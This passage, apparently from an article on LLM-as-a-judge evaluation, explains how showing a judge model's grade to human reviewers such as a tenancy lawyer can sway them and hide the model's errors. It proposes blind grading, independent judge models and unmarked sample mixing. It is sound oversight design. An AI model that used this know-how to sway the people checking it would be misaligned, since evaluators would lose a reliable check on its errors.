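Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that specialists might be harder to sway, and the themes were more subjective than a legal deadline. A tenancy lawyer who knows the 14-day rule will probably reject a grade based on 30 days. The judge model's grade is more likely to sway a lawyer who is tired, or who half remembers the rule and would otherwise have looked it up. Since the lawyer's grades are the evaluator's only check on the judge model, even a small shift towards the model's view would hide some of its errors.

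The lawyer should therefore grade first and see the judge's grade only afterwards, if at all. A second judge model shouldn't see the first one's scores either, because *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that earlier scores compromise a model's independence. Even without seeing a grade, a lawyer who knows that the judge was unsure about every case in the pile may start looking for faults. Mixing the random sample of accepted answers into the pile unmarked avoids this.
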